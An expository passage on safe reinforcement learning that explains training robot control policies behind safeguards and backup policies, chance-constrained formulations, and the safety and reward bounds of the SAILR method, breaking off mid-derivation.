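# Safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning policies deployed without intervention

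## Training with a safeguard and deploying without it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. On a physical machine, a bad action can make a walking robot fall or a car crash. Engineers therefore often train the agent behind a safeguard, a mechanism that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces those that look dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare this to the training wheels on a child's bicycle. A child who never fell with the wheels on may still not be able to balance without them, and an agent trained behind a safeguard may likewise have learned to rely on it.

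An agent that finished training without an accident may still do what the safeguard used to prevent once the safeguard is removed. It may also earn less reward because it trained with the safeguard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves bounds on both the probability of unsafe behavior and the lost reward for its algorithm, SAILR, under certain conditions.

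### States, actions, rewards and costs

Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which describes a system that moves from one state to the next depending on the agent's actions. A state includes everything about the system that affects what happens next. Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot moving on a plane, whose state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. The velocities are needed because a robot moving towards a wall half a metre away is in more danger than one standing still at the same distance.

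An action is whatever the agent can choose at one step. For the point robot, it is a push of limited force. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. For the point robot, the same push from the same state always leads to the same next state. On a wet floor, the same command might move a wheeled robot forward nine times in ten and only spin its wheels the tenth time. The agent does not need to know these probabilities beforehand.

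The reward at each step is a number, between 0 and 1 in the theory. For example, a delivery robot might get 1 when it hands over a parcel and 0 at every other step. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing these probabilities. Close to a wall, for example, the robot might brake with probability 0.9 and turn with probability 0.1.

Late rewards count for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies the reward of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in the SAILR experiments, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The value $V$ of a policy is the discounted total that it earns on average:

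$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

A policy that earns 1 at every step forever has value $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The same factor appears in SAILR's safety bound, where small errors at each step can add up to a large risk.

Safety needs its own bookkeeping. The unsafe set contains the states that the agent must avoid; for a walking robot, those in which it lies on the floor. The theory treats entry as final, so that the agent stays there for the rest of the episode (one run from a starting state) and earns nothing more. The cost $c$ is 1 at the step of entry and 0 at every other step, and the cost value $\bar V$ adds it up in the same way as reward:

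$$\bar V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Since the agent can have at most one accident per episode, $\bar V$ is the probability of an accident, discounted more the later the accident happens. A policy that falls in half of its episodes, always at step 10, has $\bar V = 0.5 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.45.

Even though a fallen robot earns no reward, a policy that sometimes falls can have a higher average reward than one that never does. Suppose a cautious gait earns 0.8 per step and never fails, for a value of 80, while a faster gait earns 0.9 per step but falls at the start of one episode in twenty, for a value of about 85.5. Training on $V$ alone favours the faster gait, even though its $\bar V$ is about 0.05.

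### One overridden action

Wagener and colleagues reward the point robot for moving fast around a circle of radius 5. Every position more than 2.5 to the left or right of the centre is in the unsafe set, so parts of the circle are unsafe, and the reward gives the robot a constant incentive to enter them.

The safeguard consists of an intervention rule, which determines which proposed actions to override, and a backup policy $\mu$, which supplies the replacement actions. For the point robot, the backup policy brakes until the robot stands still, and it does not matter that this is useless for the task.

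Suppose the robot is at horizontal position 1.95 and moves right at speed 1. With the mass and maximum force of the experiment (both 1), full braking takes ten time steps and a distance of 0.5, so the robot can still stop at 2.45, just inside the line. Now the learner's policy proposes one more push to the right at full force. The robot would still be inside the line after that step, at about 2.06, but it would be moving at 1.1. It would need another 0.605 to stop and would end up past the line, at 2.66. Even if it coasted for one step before braking, it would stop 0.05 past the line. The intervention rule compares the risk of the push with the risk of braking at once, and overrides the push. The backup policy brakes, and if it keeps control until the robot stops, the robot ends up at 2.45.

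During training, the robot follows the shielded policy, which uses the learner's action when the rule allows it and the backup policy's action otherwise. In the episode above, the robot stayed in bounds, although the learner's policy alone would have taken it out. Whether the learner's policy would still do so at the end of training depends on how the learning algorithm treats the override. SAILR treats it as the end of the episode, with a penalty.

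A backup policy discards the agent's proposed action altogether, whereas the safety filters common in control engineering are designed to apply only the smallest correction that makes it safe. In both cases, when the safeguard intervenes, the robot does something other than what the agent chose.

### Why the safeguard may be absent after training

For many systems, it is probably right to leave a working safeguard on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed behind the same filter can match, in the long run, one trained with the constraints taken into account throughout. Turchetta and colleagues similarly accept that a safety controller practical enough to use beyond training would likely be part of the agent anyway. That leaves the safeguards that can be used in the laboratory but not in deployment.

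Some safeguards need too much computation to use in deployment. In a second experiment, on a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, Wagener and colleagues used a backup policy that plans 16 time steps ahead with a model of the robot's body. Each training run took 24 hours on a 64-core server. This gives an idea of the hardware involved, but it does not prove that the planner would be too slow on a real robot, because the 24 hours cover a whole run rather than a single decision.

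Other safeguards depend on information that only a simulator or a laboratory provides. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot with a filter that ran only in simulation. They give two reasons: humanoids have little computing power to spare at each instant, and sensor noise makes their estimates of their own state inaccurate. Their filter is a short formula, which takes little computation, so the noise is probably the more important reason in their case. A filter that has the wrong position for an obstacle corrects the wrong actions. Turchetta and colleagues give the example of motion-capture equipment, which can prevent collisions only in the room where it is installed.

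The safeguard can also be a person. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human oversee an agent playing Atari games for four hours and block its catastrophic actions. They then trained a second program to imitate the human's decisions. When the catastrophes were simple, this scheme prevented all of them. For harder environments, they estimated that training alone would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

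A policy that is safe by itself is desirable even where the safeguard can stay. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shield may force the agent to take a safe but inferior course, and a shield that waits until the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes how, when an unsafe policy triggers the safety filter often, the corrections add up and the robot drifts far from its intended behaviour. The proposed remedy is to use the safety mechanism during training to improve the policy, so that the filter has less to correct later.

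### Four questions that are easy to run together

Risk during training is the chance that the shielded policy enters the unsafe set. It determines how many robots break in the process. The safeguard is there to keep this risk low, and a good one does so however bad the learner's own policy is.

Risk after deployment is the chance that the learner's policy enters the unsafe set without intervention, and a training record free of violations is poor evidence about that risk. For the half-cheetah, Wagener and colleagues also tried a safeguard that looked only one step ahead. It allowed no violations in training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe when run without it. Yang and colleagues measured the same effect in a simulated navigation task. A policy trained with their filter, and not penalized for relying on it, reached the goal in 98.8% of test environments with the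 filter on and 38.7% with it off. A policy trained without any safeguard reached the goal in 51.4%. Although this is only one task, it shows that training with a filter can leave a policy worse at running alone than training without one.

Turchetta and colleagues distinguish two ways the agent can fail once the safeguard is removed. It can enter states from which the safeguard used to rescue it, or states from which the safeguard could not have rescued it. Any bound on deployment risk has to cover both.

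A guarantee about risk alone is easy to meet, because a robot that brakes at the start and never moves again is perfectly safe. Reward therefore matters too, and the natural comparison is with the best safe policy, the one with the highest expected reward among all policies that meet the safety requirement. Comparing with the best policy of any kind would be unfair, since the point robot can earn more by ignoring the line. The safeguard itself may cause the learned policy to earn less than the best safe policy. For example, a car can sometimes swerve round an obstacle that is too close to brake for. If the backup policy can only brake, the intervention rule may intervene every time the car approaches the obstacle, so the learner never finds out that swerving works.

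Confidence in the bounds also depends on checking the theorem's conditions. Wagener and colleagues ran the point robot with a safeguard whose internal model had the wrong mass, 0.5 instead of 1, so a given force had twice the effect in the model. In the earlier episode, this model predicts that the robot can push once more and still stop at 2.42, so the rule allows the push, and the real robot ends up at 2.66. In the experiments, the wrong mass combined with the plain 0-or-1 cost led to mounting violations in training and to deployed policies with worse reward and worse safety. A cost that rises gradually near the line, which makes the safeguard more cautious, led to far fewer violations. The theorem still held in the bad runs, but it contains an error term for faulty risk estimates, and a large enough error makes the bound too loose to be useful.

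The bounds also contain $\varepsilon$, the gap between the policy that training produced and the best one it could have produced in the modified problem. A training curve does not show how large this gap is.

### Where the problem comes from

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave the field a standard of optimality, the highest expected reward that a policy can earn while its expected cost stays within a budget. Algorithms in this tradition search directly for the best safe policy. Many of them don't guarantee that the policies they try during training are safe, and those that enforce the constraint at every stage require heavy computation and are hard to scale. Control engineers used filters and fallback controllers to keep the system safe while it learned, often under strong assumptions about its physics. But it was usually unclear how the underlying policy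 would compare with Altman's standard if it ran without them, and with some designs the policy did not learn to be safe at all.

In 2020, Turchetta and colleagues came close to combining safe training with guarantees for deployment. They proved that a policy that needs intervention rarely enough is also safe without it, but they still relied on a constrained solver and gave no bound on the lost reward. A year later, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagener and colleagues presented SAILR, which they claimed provides safe data collection during training and a deployed policy with explicit bounds on its risk and on its loss relative to the best safe policy. SAILR learns with an ordinary algorithm for unconstrained problems, and to their knowledge it was the first unconstrained method with such guarantees. The guarantees require the user to supply a backup policy that is safe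 from the starting state, though not necessarily from other states, and a learning algorithm that gets close to the optimum of the problem the interventions create.

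## Stating the safety requirement and the best policy that meets it

The best safe policy depends on the exact safety requirement. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use four kinds of requirement, and a policy that satisfies one may fail another badly. Wagener and colleagues start with a limit on the probability of an accident and turn it into a limit on an expected cost. Their limit gives late accidents less weight than early ones, so a policy can meet it and still have accidents in a large share of long episodes.

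### Four kinds of requirement

Consider a delivery robot whose episodes are trips of 100 steps. Each step costs 1 if the robot is touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the total cost that the policy incurs on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

With a budget of $d = 1$, a robot complies if it brushes against an obstacle for one step on every trip, or if it makes 99 clean trips and spends the whole of the hundredth pressed against a wall. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a limit can accept violations in every episode, and consider it often unsuitable for safety-critical uses such as driving, where one collision is too many. The limit's advantage is that linear programming can find the best policy when the transition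 probabilities are known. This works because the average cost depends linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state, as Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*.

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode:

$$\Pr\left(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le T\right) \le \delta$$

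A chance constraint limits the probability that a trip includes an accident, regardless of how long the accident lasts. With a tolerance of $\delta = 0.01$, at most one trip in a hundred may include any contact. The robot that brushes an obstacle on every trip therefore no longer complies, but the one that spends every hundredth trip against a wall still does.

A requirement can also apply to each step separately. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this stage-wise limit on the probability of being unsafe with a limit on the whole episode, which control engineers call a joint chance constraint. If every step carries an independent 1% chance of contact, the robot meets a stage-wise limit of 1% but touches something on 63% of its trips. The two limits coincide when a system that enters the unsafe set can never leave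 it, as in SAILR's setting. A robot that has fallen is still on the floor at the last step, so the chance of being unsafe at that step equals the chance of having fallen at all.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses another step-wise requirement, which limits the mean cost of each decision. A low-cost decision later cannot make up for a high-cost one earlier. This is stricter than a budget for the whole episode, but small permitted risks still add up over many steps.

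Almost-sure safety means that the policy enters the unsafe set with probability zero. Zuo and colleagues come close to it with a "safe subgraph". They work backwards from the end of the episode and keep an action only if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. This excludes an action that leads to a dead end even one time in a million. Almost-sure safety may be impossible on a physical system. Schmid and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions about the system, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. No policy can then meet a limit below 100% on the chance of an accident over unlimited time, unless late accidents are given less weight.

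A designer can enforce a chance constraint with an expected-cost limit, but this can be wasteful. Every trip with an accident contains at least one unsafe step, so the average number of unsafe steps per trip is at least as large as the probability of an accident. Keeping that average below $\delta$ therefore keeps the probability below $\delta$ too. Chen and colleagues take this result from earlier work and add a bound on the reward it can cost:

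$$\hat P^\star \;\le\; P^\star \;\le\; \hat P^\star + \hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

Here $P^\star$ is the best reward under the chance constraint, and $\hat P^\star$ is the best reward under the expected-cost limit. The multiplier $\hat\lambda^\star$ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the designer loosens that limit. The two problems coincide at $\delta = 0$. For a positive $\delta$, the loss in reward can be large if $\hat\lambda^\star$ is large.

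The waste arises because a long accident counts many times. If a robot that hits an obstacle stays stuck for 50 steps, limiting the average to 0.01 unsafe steps per trip allows an accident on only one trip in 5,000, although the chance constraint would allow one in 100. Counting unsafe steps can even rank policies in the wrong order. Schmid and colleagues compare two policies over three steps. The first becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe, so it averages 0.3 unsafe steps. The second can become unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2, so it averages 0.2. The second policy therefore has the lower count, although it is twice as likely to have an accident.

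### Turning the probability into a cost

Charging only for the first unsafe step avoids this problem, and Wagener and colleagues do exactly that. Their chance constraint concerns an episode that has no fixed length. Let $\xi_h$ be the first $h$ steps of an episode. The constraint is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\Pr(\xi_h \subset \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \mid \pi)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$ add up to 1, so the left side is an average, over all lengths $h$, of the probability of getting through $h$ steps without an accident. Equivalently, it is the probability of having no accident in an episode that ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, such an episode lasts about 100 steps on average.

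To express this as a cost, Wagener and colleagues split the unsafe set into two states. The agent passes through the first for exactly one step and then stays in the second for good. Only the first state carries the cost of 1, so the total cost of an episode is either 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of an accident. This holds for every length:

$$1-\Pr(\xi_h \subset \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

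The last step is to average both sides over $h$ with the same weights. A cost at step $t$ appears in the sum for every length $h \ge t$, and the weights of those lengths add up to

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=t}^{\infty}\gamma^h=\gamma^t$$

The right side thus becomes the discounted total cost $\bar V^\pi$, and the chance constraint becomes $\bar V^\pi \le \delta$. The problem is then an ordinary CMDP, with reward value $V^\pi$ to maximise and a cost budget of $\delta$.

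The derivation contains a small inconsistency. The main text defines $\xi_h$ as the states from step 0 to step $h-1$, but the proof in the appendix sums costs through step $h$. Under the main text's definition, an accident at step $t$ first appears in $\xi_{t+1}$ and has weight $\gamma^{t+1}$, so the constraint should be $\gamma\bar V^\pi \le \delta$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is 1%. The constraint $\bar V^\pi \le \delta$ is the better one to use because it is slightly stricter and SAILR's theorem bounds $\bar V^\pi$ directly.

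Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki already used the same device in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), treating the probability of entering an error state as a second criterion beside the reward. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) extends the device to systems that can leave the unsafe region again. It adds two yes-or-no variables to the state. The first records whether a violation has already occurred, and the second equals 1 only at the first unsafe state. The expected sum of the second variable over time is the probability of a violation.

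### What discounting hides

An accident at step $t$ adds only $\gamma^t$ to $\bar V$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an accident at step 459 adds 0.0099. A policy that drives the robot into a wall at step 459 of every episode therefore meets the requirement $\bar V \le 0.01$.

A more realistic case is a small risk that never goes away. Suppose that the robot starts safe and has an accident with probability $p$ at each step after that. Then

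$$\bar V = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this equals 0.01 when $p$ is about 0.000102. The policy complies, but it has an accident in about 9.7% of 1,000-step episodes and is certain to have one eventually. If we treat discounting as a random end to the episode, only about one episode in 23,000 lasts 1,000 steps, so what happens that late hardly affects $\bar V$.

Anyone who needs a guarantee for a fixed number of steps $N$ can still get one from $\bar V$. Each accident up to step $N$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^N$, so

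$$\Pr(\text{accident by step } N) \le \frac{\bar V}{\gamma^N}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar V \le 0.01$, the probability of an accident within 100 steps is at most 2.7%. For 1,000 steps the bound is far above 1, so it is useless. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 lowers the 1,000-step bound to 1.1%, but it also raises the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the bounds of SAILR's theorem from 100 to 10,000.

Wagener and colleagues defend the weighted average by arguing that it arises naturally in discounted problems, because the discounted reward is also an average over episode lengths. This makes the reward objective and the safety constraint mathematically consistent, but it does not show that a late accident does less harm than an early one. Schmid and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead use an undiscounted constraint over a fixed number of steps. When the length of the task is known, this constraint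 more directly matches what people usually mean by the chance of an accident.

### A choice between two routes

A small example shows what the best safe policy looks like. At step 0, a robot chooses between two routes, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The route "slow" is safe and earns 0.5 at every step from step 1 on. The route "fast" leads with probability 0.95 to a reward of 1 at every step from step 1 on, and with probability 0.05 to the unsafe set, where the robot earns nothing. The values and discounted risks are

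$$V^{\text{slow}} = 0.9\times\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 4.5, \qquad \bar V^{\text{slow}} = 0$$

$$V^{\text{fast}} = 0.95\times 0.9\times\frac{1}{0.1} = 8.55, \qquad \bar V^{\text{fast}} = 0.05\times 0.9 = 0.045$$

Let the requirement be $\bar V \le 0.02$. Always taking "fast" violates it, while always taking "slow" meets it with zero risk. A policy that takes "fast" with probability $q$ has a discounted risk of $0.045q$, so $q$ can be at most 0.444. At $q = 0.444$, the value is $4.5 + 0.444 \times 4.05 = 6.3$, the highest of any policy that meets the requirement.

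The best safe policy has to randomise because only two policies here are deterministic, and neither has a risk exactly equal to the tolerance. Randomising makes every combination of reward and risk between theirs available. Schmid and colleagues prove that, for problems with one chance constraint over a fixed number of steps, choosing at random between two deterministic policies at the start of the episode is always enough to get an optimal safe policy. Their formula for the mixture gives the same 0.444 here. Xun Shen and co-authors propose similar policies, which they call flipping-based, that toss a biased coin in each state to choose between two candidate actions.

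A designer might reasonably dislike this solution because a robot that takes the fast route still has a 5% chance of an accident, even though the coin lowers the accident rate across all episodes. A method limited to deterministic policies, like the model-based algorithm of Lu and Yi, would have to choose "slow" and lose 1.8 of the 6.3.

The result also depends on which requirement the designer chooses, even with the same number 0.02:

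| Requirement | Probability of "fast" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No accident ever | 0 | 4.5 |
| At most 0.02 discounted unsafe steps, counting every step in the unsafe set | 0.044 | 4.68 |
| Accident in at most 2% of episodes | 0.4 | 6.12 |
| $\bar V \le 0.02$ | 0.444 | 6.3 |
| No safety requirement | 1 | 8.55 |

Under $\bar V \le 0.02$, the robot has an accident in 2.2% of episodes. The rate exceeds 2% because the accident happens at step 1, where discounting gives it a weight of 0.9. With $\delta = 0.05$, the robot could take "fast" every time and still meet the discounted limit.

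### When the policy has to remember the past

In SAILR's setting, the best safe policy can choose its action from the current state alone, because an accident is final and any agent that still has a choice to make has not had one.

Suppose instead that an accident on the fast route only dents the robot, and the robot returns to the fork for a second trip in the same episode. A dented robot cannot violate the chance constraint a second time, so it may as well take "fast", while an undented robot still has to limit its risk of an accident. A policy that depends only on the robot's position cannot treat the two differently. Schmid and colleagues solve this by adding a yes-or-no variable to the state, recording whether the episode has been safe so far.

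With that variable, the optimal policy stops avoiding the unsafe region once it has entered. In one experiment, a simulated vehicle under random disturbances had to approach a target while staying out of a restricted area with probability 0.9. The optimal policy had an average cost of 7,260, against 7,580 for a method that penalizes every unsafe step. Its cost was lower because it kept driving through the restricted area once inside, while the other method left as fast as possible. In another experiment, the policy had to catch as many fish as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above a safe level with probability 0.75. It caught 130 units, against 122 for the other method, and once the stock had fallen below that level, it tried to catch all the remaining fish.

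Schmid and colleagues themselves call such policies "controversial". They consider this form of the problem suitable for tasks that restart after each episode and whose constraint no longer matters once violated. The assumption that an accident ends all reward removes this particular incentive from SAILR's problem, but not the incentive to use up the tolerance. In the two-route example, the best safe policy takes all the risk the tolerance allows.

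The best action may also depend on how much cost the policy has already incurred. For example, a robot that may bump into things twice but not three times should drive differently after the second bump. Lu and Yi study a more general chance constraint, in which the discounted total cost of an episode must stay below a budget with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) proves that if the state includes the cost so far, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though that policy may have to choose actions randomly.

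Even without memory, a chance constraint makes decisions that are far apart depend on each other. Whether a robot should take a risky shortcut depends on the risks it takes elsewhere, because they all count toward the same tolerance. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, say this is why earlier planning methods either needed strong heuristics or could handle only relatively small problems. They derive a separate limit for each history of states, such that meeting every limit also meets the overall constraint. Their planner solved a problem with more than $10^{13}$ states in three minutes, and its solutions were on average a few percent below the optimum.

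### Learning under a chance constraint

When the agent has to learn the transition probabilities from data, the guarantee needs a confidence as well as the tolerance $\delta$. The tolerance limits how often a finished policy has an accident. The confidence is the probability that training produces a policy within that limit, which it may fail to do if the data happen to be misleading. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, Lu and Yi's algorithm returns a policy whose violation probability is at most $\delta$. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) likewise lets the user choose a probability of meeting the constraints and, separately, a confidence in that claim.

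Let $\delta = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 0.05$. If many laboratories each train one policy, we can expect at least 95% of the policies to fail in no more than 1% of episodes. The guarantee does not limit the failure rate of the others. In the worst case, those always fail, and a randomly chosen policy fails with probability $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05$, or about 6%.

SAILR's theorem gives a bound for any policy whose suboptimality in the surrogate problem is $\varepsilon$. The theorem has no confidence level, since an unlucky training run results in a larger $\varepsilon$. A statistical test of the finished policy has its own confidence level.

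Learning methods usually improve a policy by following a gradient, which indicates how small changes in the policy affect the quantity of interest. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) claims to give the first explicit formula for the gradient of the probability that an episode is safe. The usual formula for reward credits an action only for the rewards that come after it. The safety formula is similar, but it credits an action only if the whole episode was safe, including the steps before the action. An episode with an accident therefore contributes nothing to the safety gradient, so an agent that fails most of the time learns slowly how to be safe.

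Their 2023 paper improves on this by estimating the probability that the agent will remain safe from the next step on. The agent can then learn from the safe part of an episode that ends badly. Chen and colleagues also prove that their algorithm meets the chance constraint on average over the policies it produces during training. This is weaker than a guarantee for the final policy, since the average also meets the constraint if half the policies never fail and the other half fail with probability $2\delta$. The proof also assumes that the algorithm nearly solves an optimisation problem in each round, while the version in their experiments takes a single gradient step.

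Lu and Yi's model-based method gives a guarantee for the policy it returns. It builds a table of the probability that the policy will exceed the budget from each combination of state, remaining budget and time. At the last step every entry is 0 or 1, and each earlier entry is an average of later ones. Because the agent knows the transition probabilities only from samples, the method uses the worst probabilities compatible with the data. With high confidence, the table then overstates the risk, so a policy that meets the safety requirement according to the table is safe. The same samples can be used to check every policy, without testing each one separately.

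For each pair of state and action, the number of samples they need grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the reward. The margin $\rho$ appears because data cannot settle whether a policy exactly at the limit is safe. Lu and Yi therefore compare their policy with the best one whose violation probability is at most $\delta-\rho$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the margin cannot exceed 0.01, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the margin alone contributes at least a million for each pair. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do substantially better.

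These results assume that the learner can sample any action in any state, including the dangerous ones, as often as needed, which in practice requires a simulator. They also assume a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, and Lu and Yi do not claim that a fast one exists.

The method of Zuo and colleagues learns by acting in the environment itself. It does not need a safe policy to begin with, and requires only that one exists from the starting state, but it allows violations during training. With high probability, their total size grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. The early violations may still be unacceptable when training a physical robot. SAILR prevents most of them with its backup policy.

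## Choosing when to intervene, and how safe training then is

SAILR decides whether to override an action by comparing the risk of taking it and then handing control to the backup policy with the risk of handing over control immediately. Wagener and colleagues prove that the resulting shielded policy is almost as safe as the backup policy, whatever actions the learner proposes. The gap in safety comes from errors in the risk estimates and any extra risk the designer permits at each step. Even small amounts of either can add up to a much larger risk over an episode.

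### The risk an action adds

The rule starts from an estimate, $\bar Q(s,a)$, of the discounted probability of an accident if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup policy chooses every action after that. The backup policy's own risk in the same state, $\bar Q(s,\mu)$, is the average of $\bar Q$ over the actions it might choose there. The difference between them is the advantage:

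$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu)$$

In reinforcement learning, "advantage" usually means how much more reward an action brings than a policy's usual choice. Here it measures risk, so a high advantage is bad. The rule overrides an action if its advantage exceeds a threshold $\eta$, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. The intervention set $\mathcal I$ contains every pair of a safe state and an action whose advantage in that state exceeds $\eta$.

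For the point robot at position 1.95, braking at once is safe, so $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is 0. If the robot pushes once more and then brakes, it crosses the line at step 7, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the push has $\bar Q = 0.99^7$, or about 0.93. Because $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is 0, the push's advantage is also $0.99^7$, and the rule overrides the push at any threshold below that value.

The shielded policy $\pi'$ chooses action $a$ with probability

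$$\pi'(a\mid s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb 1\{(s,a)\notin\mathcal I\} + \mu(a\mid s)\,w(s)$$

where $w(s)$ is the probability that the learner's policy $\pi$ proposes an action in the intervention set. If the learner would brake with probability 0.4 and push with probability 0.6, the shielded robot brakes every time. A backup policy that acts randomly may itself pick an action from the intervention set, because the rule checks only the learner's proposals.

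### Estimates that are not too optimistic

In practice $\bar Q$ comes from a model or a neural network and can be wrong. Wagener and colleagues call an intervention rule $\sigma$-admissible if, in every safe state and for every action, $\bar Q$ lies between 0 and $\gamma$ and

$$\bar Q(s,a)+\sigma \;\ge\; c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\mid s,a}\left[\bar Q(s',\mu)\right]$$

The right side is the risk of the present action, calculated from the estimates for the next state $s'$. The cost $c$ is 0 in every safe state, and $\bar Q$ is 1 at the moment of an accident. The condition therefore limits how much the estimated risk may rise, on average, in one step. Suppose the estimate is 0.02 for a push and 0.10 for braking in the state that follows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\sigma$ must be at least 0.079 for the rule to meet the condition. A rule that meets it with $\sigma = 0$ is called admissible.

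Applying the inequality step after step shows how far the true risk of the backup policy, $\bar Q^\mu$, can exceed the estimate. The estimate can be too low by $\sigma$ at the first step, by $\gamma\sigma$ at the second, and so on:

$$\bar Q^\mu(s,a)\;\le\;\bar Q(s,a)+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a $\sigma$ of only 0.001 can hide a risk of 0.1.

Estimates that are never too low can still fail the condition. For example, a corridor could lead to a doorway, with a backup policy that is perfectly safe in both but whose estimated risk in the doorway is wrongly 0.3. One action in the doorway, a dash, has a true risk of 0.3, which is estimated correctly. The advantage of the dash is then zero, so the rule allows it even with $\eta = 0$. If the estimate for walking into the doorway is 0, the rule allows that too, and the learner can run a risk of 0.3 without being overridden.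 Admissibility with $\sigma = 0$ excludes this case, because the estimate for entering the doorway would have to be at least 0.297, and the rule would stop the learner in the corridor.

Overstating the backup policy's risk thus makes the rule more permissive. In one version of the point-robot experiment, Wagener and colleagues trained two neural networks to estimate $\bar Q$ and two to estimate the backup policy's risk. They subtracted the smaller estimate of the backup policy's risk from the larger estimate of $\bar Q$, so that errors would tend to make an action look more dangerous than it is.

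They list five ways to construct a rule with a known $\sigma$. The simplest is to use an existing policy that is safe from the starting state, such as braking, as the backup and compute its risk exactly. Exact risks satisfy the condition as an equality, so $\sigma$ is 0. The designer can also keep these computed risks but replace the backup policy with a greedy one, which picks the action with the lowest computed risk in each state. The computed risks then overstate the new policy's risk, if anything, and the rule remains admissible.

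A designer with several rules can combine them. For example, a car might have one backup policy that brakes and another that steers onto the hard shoulder. The combined estimate for each action is the lower of the two rules' estimates, and the combined backup policy takes the action with the lowest combined estimate. The combined rule's $\sigma$ is at most the larger of the two original values.

Planning can improve a flawed estimate. In each round of value iteration, a standard planning method, the estimate for an action becomes the discounted average of the lowest estimates in the states it leads to. In the worst case, $k$ rounds shrink the error $\sigma$ only to $\gamma^k\sigma$, which is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 16 rounds leave 85% of the error, and halving it takes 69 rounds. The point robot is an easier case. It has a top speed of 2 and can always stop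 within 20 steps, so planning slightly further ahead than that detects every accident that braking cannot prevent.

With unlimited planning, the estimate becomes the lowest achievable risk, and the backup policy becomes the safest possible policy. This rule is also admissible. Wagener and colleagues prove that it restricts the learner least among the safest rules, meaning the admissible rules with $\eta = 0$ and the lowest possible estimated risk from the start. Before its first override, the learner can reach any state and action under this rule that it can reach under another of these rules.

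The last construction is an approximation of any of the others. If the new estimate differs from an admissible one by at most $e$ everywhere, and still lies between 0 and $\gamma$, then $\sigma$ is at most $(1+\gamma)e$. This bound depends on the largest error, even if that error occurs only in a tiny part of the state space. For a point robot moving at speed 1, the true risk jumps from 0 to about 0.9 between a state where braking just succeeds and one where it just fails. Neural networks of the kind used here compute continuous functions, so the estimate must be wrong by about 0.45 somewhere near the jump, however much data it learns from. The formula then guarantees only that $\sigma$ is at most about 0.9, which is close to its maximum of $\gamma$.

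This fits what happened when Wagener and colleagues trained the point robot with the plain 0-or-1 cost. Only the version with a correct model of the robot trained safely and also earned high reward afterwards. They attribute the failure of the neural-network version, which had learned from ten million examples, to a large $\sigma$. Their main experiments use a gradually rising cost, which removes the jump.

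### A bound for any policy the learner tries

For a $\sigma$-admissible rule, the shielded version $\pi'$ of any policy satisfies

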